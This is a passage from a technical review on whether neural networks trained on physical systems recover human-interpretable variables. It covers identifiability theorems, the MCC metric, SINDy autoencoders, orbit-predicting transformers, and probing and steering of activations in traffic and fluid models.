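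These guarantees have not always held in practice. When *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) tested CITRIS on a physical system with known factors, the method failed to recover them. The cause is unclear, but it cannot be only the imperfections of real measurements, because CITRIS also failed on synthetic images of the system.

### The mean correlation coefficient

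Researchers often score recovery with the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. They compute the absolute correlation between every true variable and every latent, match each variable with a different latent so that the total is as high as possible, and take the average:

MCC = max over matchings π of (1/n) Σᵢ |corr(sᵢ, z_π(i))|

An MCC of 1 means that each variable has its own latent, up to sign and scale, which is a stricter test than probing. Suppose position q and velocity v are uncorrelated with variance 1, and a network stores (q + v)/√2 and (q − v)/√2. Each latent has an absolute correlation of 1/√2 with each variable, so the MCC is about 0.71 however the latents are matched to the variables. A linear probe that uses both latents still reaches an R² of 1.

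Here, latents that mix the two variables equally still have an MCC of 0.71. The MCC can also be low when each latent tracks exactly one variable. For example, it is only about 0.77 if q and v are Gaussian and the network stores q³ and v³. Using rank correlations raises this to 1 because cubing preserves order. Correlated variables can make the score too high. If two temperatures have a correlation of 0.9, a network that stores the first one twice scores 0.95 without separating them.

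### Physical parameters and measured states

Several recent theorems address a narrower problem that is common in engineering, where sensors already measure the state and the unknowns are the parameters of each trajectory or which measured variables influence which others.

Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*, rely on sparsity. Suppose one parameter affects only the first state variable and another affects only the second, which makes two influences in total. If a network stores half the sum and half the difference of the parameters, each state variable depends on both latents, and the number of influences rises to four. Training that favours fewer influences therefore rejects the mixture. The theorem recovers the parameters up to order and a smooth invertible transformation of each, under regularity conditions and the following criterion:

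∩ Pa(a) over all a in Ch(i) = {i}, for every parameter i

Here Ch(i) is the set of state variables that parameter i influences, and Pa(a) is the set of parameters that influence state variable a. The condition means that no other parameter may influence everything that i influences. In the two-tank example of the previous section, a preference for sparsity favoured the sum and difference of the temperatures over the temperatures themselves. That was possible because the learner was free to choose the state variables, whereas here the sensors fix them.

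A mass that moves along a line fails the criterion because stiffness and damping both act only on its velocity. In one of Baumgartner and colleagues' simulations, a mass on a spring moves in a plane with separate damping in each direction. Each damping parameter affects only the velocity in its own direction, which the spring's stiffness also affects. But the spring goes slack near the centre, where only damping acts, and this is enough to separate the parameters if the model allows influences to vary with the state.

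Baumgartner and colleagues trained each model with eight random seeds. Where the criterion held everywhere, models with a sparsity penalty reached MCCs close to 1, while ordinary networks scored lower and varied more. With the slack spring, only the sparse model with state-dependent influences had consistently high scores. All the models predicted the trajectories about equally well, so poor forecasts don't explain the differences in MCC. The tests used simulated data, and the theory requires the number of parameters to be known in advance.

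Yao, Muller and Locatello (2024) show in *Marrying Causal Representation Learning with Dynamical Systems for Science* that if the form of the equation is known and its parameters are structurally identifiable, fitting the trajectories recovers the parameters' exact values given enough data. They confirmed this on 63 benchmark systems and a cart with a pole. If the equation is unknown, the parameters are generally not identifiable, but those shared by a pair of trajectories can still be recovered as a block, up to an invertible transformation that may mix them.

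To test the second case, Yao and colleagues used sea surface temperatures from pairs of nearby places at the same latitude. A classifier trained on the shared latents identified the climate zone (tropical, temperate or polar) with 90% accuracy, compared with 47% and 70% for two baselines. This is good evidence that the shared latents together contain information about latitude. It does not show that any single latent matches latitude, and the theorem does not guarantee that one will.

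Boussard and colleagues study systems whose past continues to influence them, such as the climate. Their model is

dXₜ = G(Xₜ, Xₜ₋τ₁, …, Xₜ₋τq) dt + Σ dWₜ

where X contains the measured variables, G is the average rate of change given the present and past, τ₁ to τq are known delays, and the last term is random noise. They prove that G is identifiable, and with it the list of which variables influence which and after what delay. No transformation is left over, because people have already chosen and measured the variables. The theorem assumes that noise acts in every direction, so the system can reach every region of its state space and two different versions of G would eventually give different predictions. It also assumes that the learner can represent the true G and that the penalty on the number of influences is suitably small.

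The practical results are weaker than the theorem. On a benchmark of more than 14,000 simulated systems, Boussard and colleagues measured how well their method ranked real influences above absent ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Average scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.86 across groups of systems. The method scored best overall among those compared, but C-NODE, which lacks such a guarantee, matched or slightly beat it on several groups. One reason for the gap is that gradient descent cannot directly minimize the number of influences, so the method uses an approximation. The series were also only 1,000 steps long.

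### From identified to interpretable

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* gives reasons to doubt that people can understand a latent just because it has an identifiability guarantee. Marconato, Passerini and Teso distinguish the generating factors G, which cause the observations, from the vocabulary H of a particular person. For example, biological processes make an apple look ripe, but most people judge ripeness by redness. Theorems about hidden variables concern G, so they don't by themselves guarantee interpretability, which depends on H.

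They define alignment through a thought experiment about transferring names. A person changes one concept at a time, as if turning a knob, and watches the model's latents. The person can name a latent if two conditions hold:

- It responds to only one concept and stays the same when the others change.
- On average, it always rises or always falls as that concept increases.

The first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. The second excludes latents that carry a single concept in a scrambled form, such as one that jumps up and down as the temperature rises. The definition also covers groups of latents, which may mix concepts within a group as long as the person can follow the mixing. The latents must also reflect when one concept causes another. Heating metal changes its colour, so a person who raises the temperature expects the latent for colour to change.

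For continuous variables, several of the theorems above guarantee both conditions with respect to G, because a continuous invertible transformation of a single variable always rises or always falls. Whether the conditions also hold with respect to H depends on the system and the person. Suppose independent Gaussian disturbances of equal strength heat and cool the two connected tanks, and that both the strength of the disturbances and the opening of the valve between the tanks change from hour to hour. The sum and difference of the temperatures are then independent, and their variances change in different ways, but the individual temperatures are correlated. By its theorem, time-contrastive learning would therefore recover the sum and the difference.

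These latents are aligned for a manager who thinks about total heat and imbalance, but not for an operator who thinks about each tank's temperature, since warming tank 1 alone changes both latents. The operator could still use the latents together if the arithmetic is easy enough to follow. More data of the same kind would not turn them into individual temperatures, because the model has already found the variables that satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

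Identification can still greatly reduce the number of labelled examples needed to name the latents. Marconato and colleagues estimate that matching an unaligned representation to ℓ yes-or-no concepts may take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples, while an aligned one needs a number proportional to ℓ, since changing each concept once reveals its latent. With ten concepts, an aligned representation needs about ten interventions, while an unaligned one may need as many as 1,024 examples. The labels must come from the person who will use the model, or someone who uses the words the same way.

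## Experiments on simulated physics: which variables do networks find?

The identifiability theorems describe what a learner could recover under ideal conditions. To find out what networks learn in practice, researchers train them on simple physical systems without concept labels and then compare the latents with the known variables. The latents can match these variables to different degrees. A network may have the right number of latents, but no one can interpret them. Its latents may jointly determine the true variables, as q + v and q − v determine position q and velocity v. In the best case, each latent matches one true variable, apart from its unit, sign and zero point.

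### Latents for answering questions

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, built SciNet, a network modelled on a physicist who condenses measurements into a few numbers and then works only with those. An encoder turns the observations into latent variables, and a decoder uses these to answer a question, such as where a pendulum will be at a given time. Training penalises wrong answers, and an extra penalty favours few, statistically independent latents. Iten and colleagues prove that, if the decoder is smooth, the network needs at least as many latents as there are independent quantities on which the answers depend. Without the smoothness condition, a single latent with enough digits could encode all of those quantities.

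One test used an oscillator that obeys the same equation as the damped spring. SciNet received 50 positions from the first five seconds and had to predict the position at any time up to ten seconds. Only the stiffness and the damping varied between examples, independently of each other. The typical prediction error was below 2% of the starting amplitude. SciNet had three latents available but used only two, which matched the two varying parameters. One depended almost linearly on the damping and hardly at all on the stiffness, and the other depended almost linearly on the stiffness alone. The third latent stayed nearly constant.

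This success was partly due to how Iten and colleagues generated the data. They fixed the mass at 1, so the network could not confuse stiffness with the ratio of stiffness to mass. They also acknowledge that the result depends on sampling the two parameters independently. If stiffer springs also had more damping, as they might in a real factory, a penalty for dependent latents would discourage the network from storing the two separately. Even independent sampling did not guarantee the result, since Locatello and colleagues proved that independence alone is not enough to identify the true factors.

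In another test, a free particle hits a particle that rotates on a rod. SciNet had to predict the rotating particle's motion after the collision, given the free particle's later path and both particles' earlier paths. Its single latent tracked the total angular momentum. The researchers' choice of question and number of latents determined this result. The correct answer depends on the earlier motion only through the total angular momentum, so any single latent that supports accurate answers has to rise or fall steadily with it.

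Iten and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of latents to predict the results of measurements on qubits, the basic units of quantum information. They tested only how many latents the networks needed. The error stopped falling at two latents for one qubit and six for a pair, the numbers that quantum theory gives. They found the latents hard to interpret, partly because some natural parameters of a qubit are angles. An angle jumps from 360° back to 0°, and a network that computes a continuous function can only approximate the jump.

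The best-known test concerns the solar system. SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them for the following weeks. It had two latents, and each week it could only add a constant to each. Directions seen from Earth don't fit this rule, since Mars sometimes appears to move backwards. Directions seen from the Sun do fit, because the simulated planets moved at constant speed in circles. The trained latents were linear combinations of the two planets' angles around the Sun. (A summary box in the paper equates the latents with the angles themselves, but the main text and the plots describe combinations.)

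The rule of constant steps cannot separate the two angles, because their sum and difference also advance by constant steps. Earth advances by about 6.9° a week and Mars by about 3.7°, so the sum advances by about 10.6° and the difference by about 3.2°. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) repeated the experiment with a learned differential equation in place of the fixed rule. The learned rates were also constant, and the latents were again linear combinations of the angles.

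### Latents with short equations

Another line of work looks for latents whose equations are short. Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, or SINDy, starts from a library of candidate terms, such as z₁, z₁z₂ and sin z₁, and assumes that a few of them are enough to describe how the variables change:

dz/dt = Θ(z)·Ξ

Here Θ(z) lists the values of the candidate terms and Ξ contains their coefficients, most of which should be zero. SINDy needs suitable variables to begin with. Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, therefore combined it with an autoencoder that learns the variables z from raw measurements x. They trained both together on a sum of four penalties:

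- the error in reconstructing x from z
- the error of the equation in predicting how fast z changes
- the error in predicting how fast x changes, after decoding
- the total size of the coefficients

Every 500 passes through the data, the training procedure also permanently deleted any term with a coefficient below 0.1.

Their main example was the Lorenz system, a standard model of chaotic motion:

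dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Champion and colleagues scrambled the three variables and their cubes into 128 measurements. From these, the best of ten trained networks produced

dz₁/dt = −10.0z₁ − 10.9z₂
dz₂/dt = −0.9z₂ + 9.6z₁z₃
dz₃/dt = −7.1 − 2.7z₃ − 3.1z₁z₂

These equations look different from the original ones but have the same number of terms. After a change of units and a shift of z₃, they take the Lorenz form with coefficients of 10.0, 27.7, 0.9 and 2.7, where the true values are 10, 28, 1 and about 2.67. Each latent therefore appears to correspond to one Lorenz variable. The signs of the first two latents are undetermined, because reversing the signs of both x and y leaves the Lorenz equations unchanged.

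This result depended heavily on how the model was selected from the ten trained networks. Two had equations with 7 terms, two had 10, one had 11 and five had 15 or more. All of them left less than 1% of the variance unexplained, and the networks with 10 terms had the lowest errors. Selecting for accuracy would therefore have ruled out the correct form. Champion and colleagues chose the model with the fewest terms and used accuracy only to break ties.

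Counting terms does not always single out one equation either. In a simulation of spiral chemical waves, nine of ten networks produced equations with two terms. Three of these described a linear oscillation and six a nonlinear one, with similar errors. For a video of a swinging pendulum, five of ten networks found the correct equation, d²z/dt² = −sin z, and these five had the lowest errors. The library favours a latent that measures the angle in radians, but only because the researchers included sin z in it. If the latent were twice the angle, its equation would be d²z/dt² = −2 sin(z/2), which needs a term that the library does not contain.

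Prokop and Gelens (2026), in *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology*, warn that sparse regression can give uninterpretable results when the data are noisy and high-dimensional and the library of candidate functions is badly chosen. Champion and colleagues' method also needs nearly noise-free measurements, because it relies on rates of change. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) adds a step that separates signal from noise during training.

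### Counting the variables in a video

In these experiments the researchers chose the number of latents before training. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) instead estimated it from videos of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and flames. A network received two consecutive frames, each a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels (49,152 numbers), and predicted the next two. It needed two frames as input because a single frame does not show how fast anything is moving.

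The network had far more latents than the system had state variables, but when a system has few state variables, the latents' values fill only a thin curved sheet within the larger space. The dimension of this sheet equals the number of state variables. Chen and colleagues estimated it from the distances between neighbouring points. When the radius around a point doubles, the number of neighbours within it roughly doubles on a line, quadruples on a surface and grows by a factor of 2ᴰ in D dimensions. They then trained a second autoencoder to compress the latents to this number of variables, which they call neural state variables. Shrinking the first network to that many latents had ruined its predictions.

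The estimates of the number of variables were accurate where the answer is known, such as two for a pendulum and four for a double pendulum. Flames have no accepted number to compare with. A correct count still leaves the choice of variables open, and Chen and colleagues describe their results as candidate sets. For the pendulum, they mention angle and angular velocity, or kinetic and potential energy. But the two energies don't fully determine the pendulum's state, because they are the same whether it is to the left or right of its lowest point and whichever way it is swinging.

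*Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) refines the method by requiring the latents to change smoothly and by learning how they move from each point. The smoothness requirement rules out erratic coordinates but not mixtures of angle and velocity, which change as smoothly as the angle itself.

### Latents tied to measured features

Edwin, the method from *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* that ties each latent to an external quantity, applies to data that form a distribution, such as the density of particles at each place. The model for the share of feature i at time t is

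p(i, t) ∝ exp(−Σₖ Zₖ(t)·Yₖ(i))

The latents Zₖ change over time, and each function Yₖ shows which aspect of the distribution its latent controls. Sparse regression searches for short formulas for dZ/dt, and for Y in terms of a measured quantity such as position. Short formulas matter because the sum Z₁Y₁ + Z₂Y₂ alone does not uniquely determine the latents. It stays the same if the latents are replaced by (Z₁ + Z₂)/2 and (Z₁ − Z₂)/2 and the functions by Y₁ + Y₂ and Y₁ − Y₂. If Y₁ = x and Y₂ = x², each mixed function has two terms instead of one, so the penalty on extra terms favours the unmixed version.

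For particles diffusing in a plane, Edwin found Y ≈ 3.21x₁² + 3.35x₂². The nearly equal coefficients describe an almost round cloud, and the simulation should produce a perfectly round one. For 70 particles that stick together in clusters, it found a single latent, Z, multiplied by cluster size, so a small Z means large clusters.

A variable with a readable formula is not always one a person would have chosen. In the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process (random motion with a pull towards a resting point), Edwin found two latents with Y₁ ∝ x and Y₂ ∝ x². Together they determine the mean and variance of the distribution, but neither is the mean. With both constants of proportionality set to 1, the variance is 1/(2Z₂) and the mean is −Z₁/(2Z₂). Lowering Z₂ to widen the distribution therefore also shifts the mean, unless the mean is zero.

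In a simulation of firing neurons, the latents matched the true variables only after a linear transformation and a shift, but the learned equations captured the motion very well. For one population, the true eigenvalues were ±0.9487i and the recovered ones were ±0.9488i. This agrees with the theory of coordinate changes, which predicts that a model can have exact eigenvalues even when its latents are mixtures of the true variables.

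The paper also compares Edwin with SINDy autoencoders. Both reconstructed the data accurately, but across ten random starting points Edwin produced nearly the same equations, while the SINDy autoencoders' latents and equations differed from run to run. The comparison gives Edwin some advantage, because nobody tuned the autoencoders for these systems and the exponential form fits a spreading Gaussian cloud exactly. A person must also supply Edwin's measured features, so part of the variables' meaning comes from the data labels rather than from the dynamics.

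### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

All these methods put some pressure on the network to learn simple latents, but a standard transformer is under much less. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a transformer trained only to predict planetary orbits comes to rely on the variables of Newtonian mechanics.

The training data consisted of the positions of the sun and planets in ten million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets, recorded either weekly or every six months. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins, and each bin was treated as a token, much as a language model treats words. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next token. Its R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999, and its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of guessing that each planet stays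 where it is.

To find out what the forecasts rest on, Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is the tendency of a learner to fill gaps in scarce data in one way rather than another. If the transformer organises orbits by their Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities), then a few examples of a new quantity that depends on this state should be enough for sensible guesses elsewhere. The test has five steps:

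1. Create 100 small data sets of 100 examples each, and label the examples in each set with a different linear function of the state.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the transformer on each data set.
3. Let every copy predict the label for the same collection of new inputs.
4. For each pair of inputs x and x′, measure how similar the predictions are across the copies m_D:
   I(x, x′) = −average over data sets D of [m_D(x) − m_D(x′)]²
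5. Repeat the procedure with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state, and check whether the same pairs come out as similar.

For example, suppose a weekly record and a half-yearly record both end with a planet at the same position and velocity around the same sun. The recorded numbers differ, but the state is the same, so a model that relies on the state should give nearly the same label for both. The transformer did badly on this test, often giving similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

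A linear probe can also detect variables that the model does not use. The inductive bias probe avoids this problem by measuring the model's behaviour directly, but it can test only a description that the researchers specify beforehand.

Vafa and colleagues then tested one quantity in particular, the gravitational force between a planet and its sun:

F = G·m₁m₂/r²

The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on the planets of our solar system, giving it the correct force vector for 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on force magnitudes from 9,000 simulated two-body systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, to summarise its predictions for other systems. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies, and obtained five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and three of the five did not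 contain the distance r. The same search applied to an oracle's predictions gave the correct law every time.

The transformer's lack of information about the masses cannot fully explain its failure. Gravity pulls a heavier planet proportionally harder, so the planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, and the transformer had little chance of inferring it from positions. The oracle received the masses directly, which makes the comparison of formulas somewhat unequal. But in the solar system test, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1, which removes the planet's mass from the problem. In the larger test, they included two labelled points from every test orbit, which reveal the product of the masses. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motions do reveal the masses, and obtained an equally wrong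 law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

The five different formulas show that the transformer did not learn the law of gravitation, but they do not show that it switches between five definite laws. According to the paper's appendix, each galaxy is a random sample of 1,000 points from the same test set, with predictions from one fine-tuned model. If those predictions follow no simple formula, a search restricted to short formulas will return whichever one happens to fit each sample best.

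Vafa and colleagues suspect that such models keep only as much of the state as their training task requires. They found some support for this in the board game Othello. They took a model trained on game records and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board. It often produced a wrong board with the same legal next moves as the correct one.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure and tested three changes to the training. They used smaller, simpler data sets, in which a single planet orbits a fixed sun of constant mass.

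The first change concerns how the network receives positions. When every bin is a separate token, two neighbouring bins begin training with unrelated random vectors, and the network has to learn that they are close together. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to recover the coordinates from these vectors in the transformer released by Vafa and colleagues, and reached an R² of only about 0.86. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud. A network can hardly compute distances, let alone forces, without accurate positions.

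In experiments with sine waves, they found that the quality of this internal map depends on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V roughly as

1 − R² ≈ 0.52·V^1.33 / D^1.15

If V doubles, D has to grow by a factor of about 2.2 to keep the map equally good. Using fewer bins helps but makes the forecasts coarser. Liu and colleagues instead gave the network continuous coordinates, which contain the map from the start.

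Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to accumulating errors. A network that forecasts many steps ahead uses its own predictions as inputs, and small errors can grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Their second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every training set size.

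These two changes led to good forecasts, but forces still did not emerge as clearly as the shape of the orbit. For forces to emerge that clearly, the networks needed the third change, a limit on how many past positions they could use. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for two sets of variables. The first set was the size of the force and its two components. The second set described the planet's elliptical orbit using the half-lengths a and b of its long and short axes, and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector A, which points from the sun towards the closest point of the orbit and whose length measures how elongated the orbit is.

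| Context length | Force variables | Ellipse variables |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | R² ≈ 0.999 | R² ≈ 0.9 |
| 100 positions | R² ≈ 0.9 | R² ≈ 0.998 |

The transition between these extremes was gradual. The networks with long contexts also made better forecasts, which Liu and colleagues explain by arguing that an ellipse is more robust when it is fitted to many points.

A short calculation suggests why two positions favour the force. Newton's law, written for small time steps, gives

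rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + (Δt)²·F(rₜ)

where r is the planet's position and F the force per unit of mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so a network only has to add the force. With a hundred positions it can instead determine the ellipse and follow it.

Both sets of variables describe the same orbits. If the units make the sun's pull equal to 1/r², then a planet at distance r with speed v moves on an ellipse with

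1/a = 2/r − v²

The direction of motion determines the rest of the ellipse. Conversely, the ellipse together with the planet's place on it and its direction of travel determines the velocity, and the place alone determines the force. Take an orbit with a = 1 whose closest point to the sun is at distance 0.5:

| | Closest point | Farthest point |
|---|---|---|
| Distance r | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Speed v | 1.73 | 0.58 |
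| Force per unit of mass | 4 | 0.44 |
| Half-length a | 1 | 1 |
| Half-length b | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Length of A | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The force changes by a factor of nine while the ellipse variables stay the same. Like a spring, which can be described by its position and momentum or by its action and angle, this system can be described in two coordinate systems. Here, however, a design choice determined which was easier to decode.

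### Whether ellipses count as misaligned

The parameters of an ellipse are human-defined variables, just as forces are. Kepler used them before Newton formulated his law of gravity, and astronomers still catalogue orbits by them. Liu and colleagues nevertheless regard the force-based network as the one that has captured the mechanism, and the ellipse-based one as a curve-fitter. If alignment depends on the user, as De Felice and colleagues propose, the ellipse-based network's variables suit someone who wants to know the shape of a comet's orbit better than an engineer who needs to know how strongly the sun pulls on a spacecraft at a given moment.

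The difference matters more when conditions change. If the spacecraft fires its engine or passes near a large planet, its orbit is no longer a fixed ellipse, but adding up the forces still works. Liu and colleagues therefore speculate that a force-based network would generalise better beyond its training data, but they present no test of this. Their own force-based network would fail in at least one such case, when the sun is heavier than the one in the training data. Its input is two positions, which are enough to calculate a planet's velocity but not its acceleration, so it could not detect the change in mass. A network with a longer context could in principle detect it, but would also have to be trained on suns of different masses to use that information.

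Because the system has two good descriptions, a low score on Vafa and colleagues' probe can mean either that the model has no coherent description or that it uses a different one from the one tested. The probe measures whether a model treats inputs as similar when their positions, velocities and masses are similar. The closest and farthest points of one orbit are very different by this measure, but a model that relies on the ellipse might treat them as nearly the same. The poor map of positions makes it unlikely that this transformer represents the ellipse precisely, but the low score alone isn't enough to establish this.

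Liu and colleagues' evidence for the two descriptions in their networks comes from linear probes, and they report the best score among many layers. Even the less favoured variables reach an R² of about 0.9. With a constant sun, the force depends only on the planet's current position, which the network receives as an input, so a linear probe might recover the force from a network with enough nonlinear units even if the network doesn't use it. Probing an untrained network of the same design would be a useful comparison.

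A stronger test would intervene on the orbit networks, as Kantamneni and colleagues did on their spring networks. A researcher could rebuild the activations from the force variables, then separately from the ellipse variables. The test would show that the networks use these variables, and do not merely contain them, if forecasts with a context of two positions stayed accurate only when the activations were rebuilt from the force variables, and forecasts with a context of a hundred only when they were rebuilt from the ellipse variables.

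## Reading and steering physical quantities in trained models

It is unclear whether the orbit networks use the variables that probes can read from them. The same question arises for much larger models that forecast traffic, simulate fluids or process video. Researchers use probes to read human-defined variables from these models' activations. They then steer the models by pushing the activations in a chosen direction, and check whether the output changes as the variable's name implies. Both probing and steering results can be misleading without the right comparisons.

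### Finding a direction

Let h be the list of activations at one layer and c the value of a concept. A linear probe predicts

ĉ = w·h + b

where w contains one weight per activation. If there are more activations than examples, many choices of w fit the data perfectly, so researchers often penalise large weights. This method, ridge regression, minimises

Σ (c − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖²

over the examples, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe is a classifier. Its weights, scaled to length 1, form a concept activation vector, v = w/‖w‖. To steer with it, a researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α is the strength of the push, and lets the remaining layers run as usual.

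Another common method needs no probe. The researcher averages the activations over examples with the concept and over examples without it, and subtracts:

Δ = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

Probe weights and differences of means can give different directions. In the earlier network that stores a mass's position q and the sum q + v, a push along the position probe's weights, (1, 0), also lowers the velocity v. If masses at q = 1 and masses at q = 0 have the same average velocity, the difference of means is (1, 1), and a push along it moves the mass without changing its velocity. But if the masses at q = 1 were moving faster by 0.5 on average, the difference would be (1, 1.5), and the push would also raise the velocity by 0.5. A difference of means therefore also captures other stored quantities whose averages differ between the two groups. Probe weights have a different weakness,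 since they describe how to read a concept from the activations, which is not always how the activations change when the concept changes.

### Controls

A high probe score or a successful push can have several uninteresting causes. Each of the following controls tests for one of them.

| Control | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|
| Probe the network's input | The concept was already easy to read before the first layer |
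| Probe an untrained copy of the network | The architecture makes the concept readable without any learning |
| Probe a network trained for an unrelated task | Many general-purpose features contain the concept |
| Shuffle the labels | The probe can fit anything, given so many activations |
| Push along random directions of the same size | Any disturbance has a similar effect |
| Score the push with a probe trained on separate data | The push changes only the reading of the probe that supplied it |

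A probe can sometimes read a physical quantity about as well from an unrelated network as from a world model. In *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*, An, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained world models for robot arms, which predict the next latent state from the current one and a planned action. A probe on the task-trained latent located the robot's gripper with an error of about 34 mm. A probe on features from a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, did about as well, with an error of 29 mm. The gripper is visible in the camera image, so many networks that process images will preserve its position. Decoding the position is therefore little evidence that the world model has learned anything about how the robot moves.

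Other tests by An and colleagues address that question more directly. When they shuffled the world model's input actions between examples, its prediction error rose about 21-fold on one simulated task and 37-fold on another. On both tasks, this was larger than the error from predicting no change. They also started the simulator repeatedly from the same state, varied only the action, and used a fixed probe to decode the predicted effect on the gripper. The predicted and actual effects had correlations of 0.81 and 0.84. Features of a single photograph could not produce this result, because the photograph was the same for every action.

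### Speed and turning in traffic forecasts

Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, studied three transformers that forecast the movements of road users for self-driving cars: Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR. They sorted each recorded movement into classes with everyday names:

- Speed: low (below 25 km/h), moderate (25 to 50), high (above 50) or backwards.
- Acceleration: accelerating if the road user covered more than 1.1 times the distance it would have covered at its initial speed, decelerating if less than 0.9 times, and constant otherwise.
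- Direction: left or right if the heading changed by more than 15° in total, and otherwise straight, with a separate class for stationary road users.
- Agent: the type of road user, such as vehicle or pedestrian.

Linear probes recovered these classes well. For RedMotion, they identified the speed class with 94.5% accuracy on the Waymo data set and 75.3% on Argoverse 2, using recordings of the same length. Always answering "low" would be about 62% accurate on Waymo and 53% on Argoverse 2. The probes' scores are less surprising than they look, because the models receive past speed, acceleration and orientation as inputs. Training a probe directly on those inputs would show how much the network adds.

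To steer the model, Taş and Wagner paired examples from opposite classes of each concept, such as low and high speed, and subtracted their activations. They used the first principal component of these differences, the direction in which the differences are largest overall, as a control vector. They added multiples of this vector to the activations at every past time step. In one example from an intersection, subtracting the acceleration vector changed the forecast to hard braking, and adding it changed the forecast to moderate acceleration.

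Taş and Wagner tested the speed vector more systematically by measuring how closely the change in forecast speed followed a straight line as they increased the push. Within a range of ±50%, the R² on Waymo was 0.97. Sparse autoencoders raised it to 0.98 and gave the push a scale on which a setting of −50 reduced the speed by roughly 50%. On Argoverse 2, where the probe was less accurate, the R² was only 0.28. They conclude that a concept must be easy to separate before anyone can steer it precisely, which is plausible but rests on only two data sets. The fit also depended heavily on which speeds they used to build the vector. The R² fell below zero when they contrasted moderate and high speeds instead of low and high ones.

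As a practical test, the researchers created artificial recordings in which all road users moved at about half their real speed, by stretching the first half of each future path over the full time. RedMotion, which had learned from normal traffic, forecast these paths badly. The average distance between the true path and the best of its six forecasts was 3.27 metres. With the speed vector at −50, the distance fell to 1.17 metres without any retraining. However, the researchers knew how much to slow the forecasts, and shortening the forecast paths might have worked too.

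What the vectors represent is less certain than their effects. The vector from decelerating to accelerating and the vector from pedestrian to vehicle are only 6.8° apart, and both lie within 12° of the speed vector. Unrelated directions among RedMotion's 128 activations would usually be within about 10° of a right angle, so these three vectors are nearly the same. Taş and Wagner consider this natural, since all three are associated with faster motion. But a push along the pedestrian-to-vehicle vector may do little more than make the predicted motion faster. A researcher could separate agent type from speed by comparing pedestrians with vehicles that move equally slowly.

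The turning vector has a similar problem. When the researchers pushed a left-turning vehicle strongly to the right, the model forecast that it would stand still, and when they pushed it to the left, the model forecast that it would speed up. They suggest that the rightward push cancelled the left turn in the recorded past, making the vehicle look stationary, and that drivers normally accelerate as they leave a curve. A simpler explanation is that the left-to-right vector is at about 123° to the speed vector, so a push to the right is partly a push towards lower speed, and a push to the left is partly one towards higher speed. In another example, raising the speed of a vehicle before a right turn also changed its route. This could be a sensible response to the road layout, or the same mixing of speed and direction.

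### Trends, vortices and other flows

In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that describe the shape of a curve, such as trend and periodicity, in models trained on many kinds of time series. By steering the activations, they could add a trend or a periodic pattern to a signal that had none. They also found blocks of neighbouring layers with very similar activations, and used this redundancy to prune the models. Such redundancy is one reason failed interventions are hard to interpret. An added trend is easy to verify in the output, but adding a straight line to a finished forecast would also produce one. The result is therefore informative about the model only if steering changes the forecast in ways that depend on the rest of the signal.

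For physical simulations, it is harder to say whether the output is right. Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, worked with Walrus, a large transformer trained on simulations of fluids, exploding stars, sound waves and other systems. Walrus receives a series of past states and predicts how the system will change in the next step. The researchers chose simulations of shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other. In some, the layers roll up into vortices, and in others the flow stays smooth, or laminar. They recorded the activations just before Walrus converts them into a prediction, standardised them and took the difference of means between the two groups:

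Δᵢ = mean(hᵢ in vortex flows) − mean(hᵢ in laminar flows)

for every position i in space and time. During later simulations, they added a multiple of Δ to the activations at every step and rescaled the result to its original length.

Subtracting Δ from a flow with two prominent vortices gradually removed them. Because Walrus predicts changes, the subtraction might have merely suppressed all change, leaving the fluid in its smooth initial state. To rule this out, Fear and colleagues also added Δ to laminar flows. Small amounts produced slight disturbances and moderate amounts produced well-formed vortices, neither of which could result from suppressing change.

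Two other contrasts worked. The first came from flows with the same viscosity but different rates of diffusion. Adding it blurred the boundary between the fluids, and subtracting it sharpened the boundary. The second came from identical simulations recorded at different frame rates, and it made vortices form earlier or later.

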